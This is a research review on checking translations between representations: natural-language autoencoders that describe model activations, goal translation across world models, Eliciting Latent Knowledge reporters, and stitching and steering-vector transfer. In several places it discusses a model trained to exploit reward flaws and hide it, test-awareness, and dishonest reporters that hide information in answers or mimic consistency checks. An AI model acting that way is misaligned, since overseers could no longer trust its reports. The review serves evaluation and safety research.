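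Bazzani and Mossing looked for things that a model represents but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of these questions, Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. Some of this advantage may come from the warm start, which used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to show the verbalizer what to mention. But the verbalizer received only activations in these tests, so it must have used them to distinguish the writers.

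Longer training helped with some tasks and hurt others. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLA became less useful for dating books and for identifying how Qwen had solved a math problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. The verbalizer may drop information useful to an auditor to make room for details that help G more. Choosing when to stop training therefore requires scoring the descriptions as well as the round trip.

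Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims directly, with another model as judge. When they did so throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. In one case, the source text mentioned Cornell gift cards for students of Korean. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation". When they added the reward only for a final 50 steps, claims about the text became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The NLA also became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

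For NLAs without such training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to be much use for judging single claims.

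They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so G wasn't relying much on exact wording or order. But these tests can't detect a false description. If the verbalizer describes recipes as texts about dogs, the French translation is still about dogs, and G can rebuild the recipe's activation just as well.

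### Steering with edited descriptions

Because G turns any text into an activation, a researcher can edit a description and test whether the edit changes what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, suggesting that the model was already planning its rhyme. They then intervened in three steps:

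1. Replace the rabbit and its rhyme in the description with a mouse. "Rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrots" becomes "cheese".
2. Rebuild an activation from each version and take the difference, Δ = G(edited) − G(original).
3. Add this difference to the model's real activation h at the line break, giving h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength.

At high enough strength, the intervention stopped the model from ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Using the difference cancels out any error G makes on both descriptions. Replacing h with the rebuilt activation itself didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but the same replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

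The experiment shows that G's output can affect the model in a way that fits the words. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because adding "mouse" to an activation might produce a mouse even if the model hadn't planned any rhyme. A useful control would make the same kind of edit to a claim known to be false. If that steers the model just as well, successful steering can't confirm claims.

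A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting difference vector made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't contain the word the model then produced, so a simple boost to that word can't explain the result. The behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

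### Is a sufficient description a true one?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description is *sufficient* to pick out an activation. Suppose a description makes two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. G may be able to reconstruct the activation from the first claim alone. If so, deleting the second claim would not affect the round trip. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new words moved G's output away from the activation.

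The false-start experiment supports this for claims about the source text, since almost entirely false descriptions scored nearly the same as the control. The deletion results are also consistent with it. True claims helped G most, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to suggest that the score rewards closeness to the activation, and that true claims help most because they tend to be closest.

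They go too far when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to claims about what an activation does. The edits from "rewarded" to "penalized" show that such claims can change G's output, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Suppose a model sometimes softens bad news and sometimes delivers it plainly, and its activations differ accordingly. Descriptions that distinguish the two cases let G rebuild the activations more accurately, so the reward favors them.

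The reward doesn't ensure the verbalizer uses the right words for each case, since G could learn to undo a consistent swap of words. The words keep their ordinary meanings mainly because both models can already process English at the start and learn from mostly sensible summaries. When the researchers degraded this starting point, round-trip training did little to correct it.

Claims about why a model acted are even harder to check. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a symbol marked the right answer 30 times and then a wrong one. When Qwen chose a wrong answer, they repeated the question without the misleading mark to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from NLA descriptions which errors the mark had caused. Its performance improved early in training, but neither longer training nor any of their changes to the method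 improved it further. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

Šekrst and Geld suggest testing such claims by editing them. If editing a claim doesn't change G's output, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If the output does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two outputs and check whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts. This test is a sensible minimum and needs no new tools. But successful steering is ambiguous in the way already described, and failed steering may only mean that the NLA reads the wrong layer.

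Šekrst and Geld also object that independent confirmation is hardest to get for the claims that matter most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect whether Claude represented that it was being tested. Signs of this became more common when the researchers steered the model toward such awareness, and tended to become less common when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that it might represent artificial-sounding prompts or a familiar benchmark format rather than a belief about being tested, and these experiments don't settle which.

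### How auditors use the descriptions

Anthropic's researchers treat an NLA description as a lead to investigate. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. In another case, the model gave 491 as the answer to a sum even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested it was relying on an answer it had worked out earlier, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this.

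NLAs have also helped an auditor find a motive that was deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that an automated auditor with an NLA discovered the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

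An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging neighboring activations before describing them. Averaging made it easier to detect that Qwen had invented a fact, because the signs extended over the whole invented passage, but harder to recover a secret word, because the word was most detectable at a single token.

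Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by independent methods before trusting them fully. In Anthropic's December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal less about what it is doing, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

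## Checking whether a goal survives translation

Some translations need to preserve a goal. Suppose an AI system assigns values to the states of its old model of the world, with a dog worth 1 and a wolf worth −10, and then adopts a new model with different states. It needs values for the new states, but nobody can look up the right ones. A natural check is to translate the old states into the new model and back. This can lose a lot of detail without affecting the goal, but losing even one small distinction, such as the one between dogs and wolves, can ruin it.

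In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms, then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the problem, since the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the designer wants to change the outside world, and an agent can manipulate its readings.

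### The algebra of a translated goal

Let A be the old model and B the new one. The goal is a utility function U, which gives each state of A a number. To value a state y of B, the agent translates it into A and looks up the result:

V(y) = U(G(y)).

So the goal moves from A to B by means of the translator that runs from B to A. Carrying V back again gives a state x of A the value V(F(x)) = U(G(F(x))), and the goal's error at x is

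U(G(F(x))) − U(x).

If U is linear, U(x) = w · x, then the error in U is w · (G(F(x)) − x). Only the part of the round-trip error that lies along w affects U, and even a small error in that direction can change U a lot if w is large.

Running the same check from B can miss states that G translates badly. The value of y is U(G(y)) before a B-to-A-to-B trip and U(G(F(G(y)))) after it. The difference is the goal's error at the state x = G(y). If every state of A returns intact, this difference is zero for every y, however badly G translates it. The trip from B therefore has to compare the states y and F(G(y)), not their values.

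### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc wanted a method for finding F and G that depends on the structure of the two models and not on the labels of their states. If the models have the same structure, the translators should match them exactly, and if the structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

His models have a finite number of states, and both use the same actions and sensor readings. For each action a, a matrix T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second matrix S gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. F and G are also matrices of probabilities, so one state can translate into a mixture of several. The method looks for the F and G that minimize

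Σₐ D(T_Bᵃ ‖ F T_Aᵃ G) + D(S_B ‖ S_A G) + Σₐ D(T_Aᵃ ‖ G T_Bᵃ F) + D(S_A ‖ S_B F).

D compares two matrices column by column, adding up p log(p/q), where p is the model's own probability and q is the one obtained through translation. (The published formula has an extra translator in each sensor term, which must be a slip because the matrix sizes wouldn't fit.)

The first term predicts the effect of an action in B by translating the state into A, taking the action there and translating the result back. If an action left every state unchanged, its terms would measure only the two round trips. Taking an action between the two translations makes it harder for a wrong matching to pass the test. The test then detects a swap of two states unless the swap leaves every prediction about actions and readings the same.

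De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and then learns that there are five. The agent can step left or right and sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The search found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave these results. The last column shows the same translators applied to a different goal, standing on the second square from the left.

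| New square | G translates it as | Chance of returning to itself | Value, original goal | Value, second-square goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old square 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | old square 2 | 71.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | old square 2 or 3, about equally | 27.6% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | old square 3 | 71.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | old square 4 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc describes both round trips as close to perfect, which overstates their accuracy, since the middle square usually comes back as one of its neighbors. The original goal still survives because it gives the three inner squares the same value. The second-square goal changes more, giving the second square 0.85 instead of 1 and the third square 0.14 instead of 0 when translated back to the old corridor.

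He presents the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. One objection to its basic approach is that the agent rarely needs to search for a translator, because the evidence for a new model usually explains how it relates to the old one. Someone who learns special relativity, for example, also learns how to convert the old velocities. Theories that people work out step by step do come with this kind of explanation, but a neural network trained from scratch does not.

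A more serious objection is that U(G(y)) can be too coarse. Suppose the old model has positions 0 to 9 on a line, each with a value equal to its number, and the new one has positions 0 to 99. If G divides by ten and rounds down, V(y) = U(G(y)) increases only at multiples of ten, so an agent at position 90 gains nothing by going on to 99. A steady rise seems closer to the original intention. The proposed remedy is to consider every V that preserves each old position's value on average, and choose the most plausible one, judged by qualities such as smoothness, symmetry and simplicity.

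G can smooth out these steps by returning probabilities. In the corridor, for example, if the old squares are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new ones are worth about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. But the score doesn't guarantee a smooth result, because a round trip doesn't distinguish the staircase from the slope. If F spreads each old position evenly over its ten new ones, both give back the original values.

### When acting on the goal changes the mix

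Suppose now that B merges dogs and wolves into "canine", and that 1 canine in 1,000 is a wolf. G translates "canine" as "dog" with probability 0.999 and "wolf" with probability 0.001, so the merged state is worth

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10) = 0.989.

When the goal is translated back to A, it values dogs and wolves both at 0.989, whereas the original goal valued a dog at 1 and a wolf at −10. These errors cancel exactly when averaged over the original mix of animals. Any average can hide a rare failure, but here the agent's choices can make the failure common.

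If a fraction w of the canines the agent obtains are wolves, their true average value is 1 − 11w, but the translated goal assigns them 0.989 whatever w is. The true value is negative once more than 1 in 11 are wolves, and it is −4.5 when half are. This can happen even if the agent doesn't recognize wolves. It may only have learned that canines are easiest to find in the forest, and the translated goal gives it no reason to look elsewhere.

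Fitting G more accurately wouldn't help, because 0.989 was correct for the original mix. It is more useful to find states of A that the round trip maps to the same state and compare their values under U. Dogs and wolves differ by 11, so no change in the mix can make the average value of a canine wrong by more than 11. The evaluator can rank contrast pairs by this difference and test those with the largest first.

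A cautious designer could give "canine" the value of its worst member, −10. The agent would then avoid wolves, but it would also avoid dogs. The designer could instead keep the old model running to measure the mix of dogs and wolves that the agent's plans produce. Refitting G to that mix corrects the value of "canine", but the agent's plans may then change and shift the mix again.

### States that the forward translator never reaches

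The A-to-B-to-A trip tests G only on F's outputs. An agent that searches B for the highest value of V may reach states that F never produces, where G is untested.

Suppose B distinguishes real dogs from robot dogs, while A has no concept of a robot. F translates "dog" as "real dog", and G translates both kinds as "dog", which is worth 1. Every state of A returns unchanged from a round trip through B. But if robots are cheaper, the agent will fill the yard with robots. Comparing values before and after a round trip from B doesn't reveal the problem, because the robot dog comes back as a real dog and both are worth 1. Comparing the states does reveal it, because they differ.

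This failed round trip doesn't determine how much value the goal should give a robot dog. The round trip also fails for coat color, which may have nothing to do with the goal, so someone has to decide which failures matter. It makes sense to start with the states that the agent's plans lead to, because a random sample from B may contain few of them.

A successful round trip from B doesn't guarantee that the goal survived translation either. If G and U are both linear, V usually keeps rising in one direction, and an agent searching for high V will go as far in that direction as it can. Vectors far from the fitting data can still come back intact, as Bouman and Heskes found with autoencoders.

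### Translating with no bilingual speaker

In the cases so far, someone understood both models well enough to notice a mistake. Now suppose a language model learns from a large amount of English and a large amount of an unfamiliar language, without any translations, and becomes fluent in both. No one speaks both languages. The model has probably learned enough to translate, but it is not clear how to train it to do so. People can't rate its translations because they can't read the originals.

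Having two copies of the model argue before a judge may not help. Suppose one claims that a word means "treaty" and the other claims it means "truce". The evidence is spread thinly over thousands of sentences, and interpreting each sentence requires agreement about its other words. The model may not even be able to cite the evidence, just as few fluent speakers can list the sentences from which they learned a word. The same difficulty arises when a model predicts that a business plan will succeed but can't give reasons people can check.

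A round trip can't settle the dispute, because if the translation consistently confuses treaties with truces, G can reverse the confusion. A round trip can also penalize honest uncertainty. The best available translation of a word might be "a small animal, perhaps a kind of rodent", which G can't reliably turn back into the original word. A confident wrong guess would score better if G had learned to turn it back into that word.

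Testing whether the translation helps predict something would be more informative. One proposal is to train a helper model that explains phrases to an English speaker, who then tries to predict the next word of the foreign text. Confusing treaties with truces should make some of those predictions worse. But the helper could also improve predictions by hinting at the next word instead of explaining the phrase, so the proposal needs a way to favor genuine explanations, which it doesn't specify.

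In *Alignment as Translation*, Wentworth (2020) argues that the central problem in getting AI to do what people want is translating human concepts, such as "oak tree", into the terms of a detailed physical model. He considers a round-trip incentive in which one group translates English into Korean, another translates it back, and both earn a reward if the result matches the original. He doubts that such incentives can avoid surprising failures in unusual cases.

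A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines an AI that follows a person's instructions in a game world, and a second AI that inspects the world and reports on it. Both earn a reward if the report matches the instructions. The commenter expects the first AI to write the instructions down somewhere in the game and the second to read them out. This is another case of hidden information, though here the message could be in plain English. Training the reporting AI separately would prevent the two from developing a private code, but the reporting AI could still read instructions written in plain English.

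Wentworth and another commenter disagree about how useful a mostly correct translation is. The commenter suggests that a system that avoids 95% of problems could help build one that avoids 99%, and so on. Wentworth replies that a dictionary with 95% accuracy contains no new evidence about its own mistakes, and that most of the risk and value lie in the rare cases. The commenter answers that people can get new evidence by watching what the system does. That works if the failures show up in testing and the first ones are survivable. In the dog and wolf example, the failure would be hard to find until the agent started acting, and easy to find after that.

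### Reporting what a predictor represents

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor predicts what the security camera will show after a proposed series of actions, and people choose actions whose predicted video looks good. But some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly, so Christiano et al. want to train a *reporter* that answers questions from the predictor's internal state.

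Here the human model of the world is A, the predictor is B, and the reporter is G. The goal, that the diamond is in the vault, is a function of human concepts. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human concepts. A *human simulator* infers what a person watching the video would believe. They give different answers when a theft leaves no visible sign.

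Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, but a hacked camera still shows it. The human simulator translates this state as "the diamond is in the vault", and a correct F translates that back into the state for a real diamond. The B-to-A-to-B trip fails, as it should. But it would also fail with an honest reporter, because the predictor represents many details that people have no concept for. If the evaluator compares only the predicted videos, the trip succeeds.

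The A-to-B-to-A trip succeeds whenever it starts from a situation that a person would judge correctly from the video. Starting from "stolen, with no visible sign" would expose the human simulator, but only if F can find the predictor's state for such a theft. Anyone who could build that F would already know how the predictor represents tampering.

De Blanc's score has the same weakness. Christiano and colleagues point out that the score is best when G translates a tampered scene as the scene the sensors appear to show. That translation reproduces what people expect to happen next, but it is the mistake the reporter has to avoid.

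"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests comparing the reporter's answers across many inputs. In its example, the actions include repeated access to one memory location, which gives a 49% chance of tampering according to the predictor. People see no significance in the repeated access and put the chance at 1%. The chance of actually stopping the thief is also 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time, and the human simulator attributes half of those cases to tampering and half to a successful defense. It reports each in about 25% of all cases but almost never reports both, although two independent events that common would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defense in 1%, without this suspicious lack of overlap. Penalizing the lack of overlap would therefore favor the direct translator.

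But a dishonest reporter could learn to produce whatever patterns people check for, and might even look more consistent than an honest one, since the human model contains errors. Christiano and colleagues hope that keeping up a consistent false story would take more computation than answering honestly. But they found that a dishonest reporter might save computation by detecting the human model's errors with a model only slightly larger than the human one, instead of running the whole predictor. They call their argument far from watertight. They reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so these counterexamples show what could go wrong, not how often trained reporters would behave this way.

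### Rebuilding the predictor's state from the answers

The Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one group of proposals that amounts to a B-to-A-to-B trip. A second model tries to rebuild the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward if the second model succeeds. A direct translator's answers can distinguish a real diamond from a perfect fake, but a human simulator's can't, because it gives the same answers for both.

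The first objection is that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or answer arbitrarily whenever people don't know the truth. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no questions that people can't answer, and the true answer to each is "no" 99% of the time. Honest answers carry about 0.08 bits each, or 1.6 bits in total, while arbitrary answers can carry 20 bits in total. The reconstruction reward would favor the arbitrary answers.

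Several proposals address this by allowing only short, fixed answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. Another option is to penalize long or unpredictable answers. This discourages hidden codes, but it also limits how much an honest reporter can convey, and it works only if the code is less predictable than the truth.

These fixes don't rule out the Alignment Research Center's harder counterexample. The reporter could invent a complete, consistent story that fits the video and encode information in the details that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Evaluators could exclude irrelevant questions like that one. But if tampering is plausible, the video also leaves open whether it happened, so the reporter could use that answer as part of its code. Computing such a story may not always be feasible, and the Alignment Research Center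 treats its feasibility as an additional pessimistic assumption.

Another proposal uses the round trip to help the predictor compute. The reporter translates the predictor's state into human concepts, a separate system reasons about it in those terms, and the result goes back to the predictor. An honest description could save the predictor some computation, while a human simulator gains little because it has already done the human reasoning itself. The counterexample is a reporter that describes an imaginary computer in the corner of the vault, running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The reasoning system would work out the computer's output, and the predictor would get a useful result from a description that has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

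For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters in different ways and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. They argue that a reporter which fails on unfamiliar cases will probably do so by imitating human beliefs, so an alarm that no human observer would have raised deserves attention. This resembles giving a merged state the value of its worst member, and it likewise produces false alarms. It also works only if at least one reporter detects the tampering.

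More recently, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for tasks that people can't supervise reliably. It introduced datasets built around three realistic difficulties and used them to test existing methods and two newer ideas: ensembles, and combining unsupervised training with training on easier, labelled problems. The newer ideas sometimes did better, but no method performed reliably on all three difficulties.

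## Testing the translated vector inside the other network

A large error in a vector may have no effect on a network's later layers, while a small one may have a strong effect, so the distance between two vectors doesn't show whether they would lead to different outputs. An evaluator who can run the networks can check this by inserting the vectors and comparing the outputs. In a *return test*, A continues from its own vector after it has been translated to B and back. In a *stitching test*, B continues from F(x). In an *edit test*, the evaluator changes one concept in A, translates the change and checks whether B's behavior changes to match.

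### Returning the vector to A

For the return test, the evaluator runs A up to the chosen layer, replaces x with G(F(x)) and runs the rest of A. This test does not require running B. With a language model, the evaluator can compare the average loss with and without the replacement, or measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. The divergence is more sensitive, because the average loss can stay the same while some predictions improve and others get worse.

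A rise in loss is hard to interpret without a scale. If L_A is A's normal loss, L_trip its loss after the round trip and L_mean its loss when it receives its mean vector every time, the share of the vector's usefulness that survives is

(L_mean − L_trip) / (L_mean − L_A).

Adding random noise of the same length as the round-trip error also gives a useful comparison. If the round trip does more damage than the noise, its errors lie mostly in directions that A relies on.

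The return test can detect the loss of a distinction that A uses, even one that accounts for only 1% of the variance. But it can't detect a wrong matching or hidden detail, because no network has to use F(x). Chen and colleagues sent vectors from their smaller Pythia model to the larger one and back, and the smaller model's loss rose only from 3.60 to 3.62. When the larger model continued from the translated vectors, its loss was 3.99, which is higher than both the smaller model's 3.60 and its own normal loss of 3.14.

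### Running B on the translation

The stitching test gets its name from *model stitching*, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. In a language model, F has to translate the vector at every token position. Otherwise, B's later layers can make up for information missing from the translated vectors by using B's own vectors at neighboring positions.

The main baseline is B's output on the same input without any replacement. This is a better comparison than the correct answer, because a good translation should also reproduce B's mistakes. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Oozeer and colleagues that measured the divergence between B's next-token probabilities with and without the replacement. Giving B the translation of an unrelated input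 provides a lower baseline. A's own performance helps explain a poor result, because F can't supply information that A lacks.

Unlike the return test, this test can expose a wrong matching, but only if the error changes B's output. If B only reports whether a photograph shows an animal, a translator that swaps cats and dogs will pass. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) stitched image classifiers and scored them on 100 narrow classes and on the 20 broad classes that contain them. With rare exceptions, the stitched networks kept at least as much of their normal accuracy on the broad classes as on the narrow ones. It is therefore best to compare B's most detailed output.

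B can also do badly with vectors that are close to the right ones, as happened with crossed decoding in the motion experiment.

### Good scores on unnatural vectors

A stitched network can perform well even when F's outputs look nothing like B's real vectors. Suppose B's later layers classify an input as a dog whenever one coordinate is positive, and that coordinate is about 1 in B's own vectors for dogs. If F sets it to 50 for every dog, the stitched network will still classify them all correctly. Training F to improve B's answers can encourage this, because the loss keeps falling as B's confidence in the correct answer rises.

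Balogh and Jelasity (*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, 2024) compared this kind of training with fitting F directly to B's vectors. They used ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. They checked whether stitching accuracy was highest between layers that ought to be most alike.

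| Layer that should score highest | Network type | F fitted to B's vectors | F trained on B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same layer of the same network | ResNet | 100% | 64% |
| | Transformer | 100% | 24% |
| The corresponding layer of another network | ResNet | 66% | 35% |
| | Transformer | 12% | 10% |

When F was trained on B's answers, a layer often appeared more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each layer to recognize activations unlike those that ordinary images produce. The detectors could usually separate the stitched vectors completely from B's real ones, even though the stitched network classified images very well. Complete separation sometimes occurred even when a layer was stitched to itself and training started from a map that changed nothing. When F was fitted directly to B's vectors, high accuracy came with natural-looking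 vectors.

Grant (2025) makes a related criticism in *Model Alignment Search*. A stitch needs only a few vectors that trigger the right behaviors, so it can succeed without reproducing the normal variation in B's vectors.

These are good reasons to fit F to B's vectors and keep it fixed during the stitching test. Chen and colleagues and Sudakov and colleagues fitted their language-model translators this way, so the objection applies less to them. Training F on B's answers is still useful for showing that two representations are incompatible, because a failure is stronger evidence when F was trained to pass the test. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers, so it isn't clear how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

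Fitting F to B's vectors has a weakness too, because it penalizes errors in directions that B's later layers ignore. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes training the stitch so that B's activations match their normal values from the stitched layer up to the last layer before the output. An evaluator can make the same comparison without training by recording B's later activations during the stitching test. If those activations are very unusual, a correct answer is weak evidence for the translation.

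### Changing one concept

The edit test has four steps:

1. Find a change Δ to A's vector that changes one concept, for example from a contrast pair, and confirm that it has the intended effect on A.
2. Translate the change by computing F(x + Δ) − F(x).
3. Add the result to B's own vector for the same input and let B finish.
4. Compare B's output with its output for an input in which the concept really is different, and check that nothing else has changed.

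If F is affine, with F(x) = xP + b, the translated change is ΔP. Chen and colleagues therefore leave out b when they translate such directions. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) includes b in its formula, which adds the same offset to every concept.

For example, suppose A and B both represent a photograph with two numbers. The first is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the second is 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. A correct translator would copy both numbers, but suppose F swaps them and G swaps them back.

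| Test | Photograph | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Dog outdoors | (1, −1) → (−1, 1) → (1, −1), and A answers "dog, outdoors" | Pass |
| Stitching | Dog outdoors | B receives (−1, 1) and answers "cat, indoors" | Fail |
| Stitching | Cat outdoors | B receives (−1, −1) and answers "cat, outdoors" | Pass |
| Edit, cat to dog | Cat outdoors | B's vector changes from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1), and B answers "cat, indoors" | Fail |

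Changing the cat to a dog in A adds (2, 0), which F translates as (0, 2). In B, adding (0, 2) changes the location instead of the animal. The return test passes for every photograph, and the stitching test does too if the test set shows dogs only indoors and cats only outdoors. The edit test still fails because it changes the animal without changing the location.

The edit test covers only the concepts that the evaluator changes. The stitching test is still necessary because the edit test can't detect a constant error in F, which the subtraction removes. B may also give the expected answer because the change directly favors a particular word, as can happen when steering with edited text.

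Suitable controls are a random direction of the same length, a direction computed from shuffled labels, and a direction found in B itself. Random directions may be too weak a control. In *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a direction transferred to a model with 70 billion parameters raised the rate of the behavior under study by 27.5 percentage points, but a direction computed from shuffled labels raised it by 46.5.

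Grant's method applies the same idea in both directions. For each network, it learns a rotation that gathers one variable, such as a count, into a few coordinates. It then swaps those coordinates in one network for the other's and undoes the receiving network's rotation. One task is to read a series of symbols and then produce the same number of responses. If network A has counted five symbols and network B has counted two, B should give five responses after receiving A's coordinates. The score is the share of held-out swaps that produce the expected behavior.

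The method also swaps values between two runs of the same network, which provides a baseline. If a swap within B fails, the chosen coordinates don't isolate the count, so a failed swap from A is weak evidence against the translation. Because the rotations are trained to make swaps succeed, a high score shows that a working correspondence exists, but not that a separately fitted F has found it.

### Steering vectors between language models

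Chen and colleagues ran a version of the edit test on the Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a *steering vector*, the average difference between a model's activations on text in that language and on English text. They set the model's activation along this direction to its typical value for the language. None of the 163 prompts asked for a response in another language, and without steering at most 1% of responses were in the target language.

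| Target language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

German transferred almost perfectly in both directions, while Greek almost completely failed to transfer from the small model to the large one. Transfer tended to work better for languages that were more common in web text, which the translators were trained on. So Greek may have failed because it was rare in F's training data.

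The French result shows why success rates are worth reporting alongside their ratio to the native baseline. The transferred vector worked far better than the 9B model's own, which suggests that the native vector was poor but doesn't show that translation improved the concept.

These translators were trained for round trips, and a round trip barely raised the small model's average loss, so that average couldn't have been used to predict the failure with Greek. Chen and colleagues don't report round-trip results for each language, so we can't tell whether those results would have predicted which steering vectors failed.

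The round trip is more directly relevant to their transfer of learned features. Running the small model's sparse autoencoder on the large model's vectors requires translating them into the small model's space and back, so the round trip's error would remain even if the autoencoder were perfect. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 21% in the small Gemma model to 42% in the large one, and from 11% to 39% for GPT-2.

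The transferred autoencoder was still a useful starting point. For the Pythia models, it reduced the computation needed to train a good autoencoder for the larger model by 30 to 50%, after counting the computation used to fit the translators. In GPT-2, features related to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features related to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. An average over many features can therefore be high even when the feature an evaluator needs has transferred badly.

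### Probes and two-way interventions

Sudakov and colleagues used matched prompts to fit translators between seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each translator predicts a layer of model B from a weighted mixture of model A's layers. They fitted the translators without a round-trip penalty, even though they used both directions for steering. They translated A's activations into B, applied a steering vector found in B and translated the resulting change back to A.

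This is a stronger test than an ordinary round trip, because the steering vector comes from B and doesn't depend on either translator. A wrong G would send it in the wrong direction in A. But if both translators are affine and the steering vector v is simply added, the change that reaches A is

G(F(x) + v) − G(F(x)) = vQ,

where Q is G's matrix. F has cancelled out, so success would be evidence only for G. The translators in this experiment were nonlinear, so F could still affect the result. On average, their method steered more successfully than the alternatives on all three test sets.

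They also took a probe trained on B to detect false answers to trivia questions and applied it to F(x). It scored 0.66 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a competing method based on optimal transport, the score was 0.64 to 0.65, even though that method's translation was closest to the correct vector only 3 to 4% of the time, compared with 81 to 85% for the new method. A probe can therefore work almost as well on a much worse translation, so its success is weak evidence that the translation preserves anything beyond the one distinction the probe detects. The main comparison doesn't include a probe trained on A, so it isn't clear how much accuracy was lost in translation.

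*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compared translated steering vectors with native and random ones in a Llama model. Rotations worked best and preserved much of the native vectors' effect, while linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results.

### Success in only one direction

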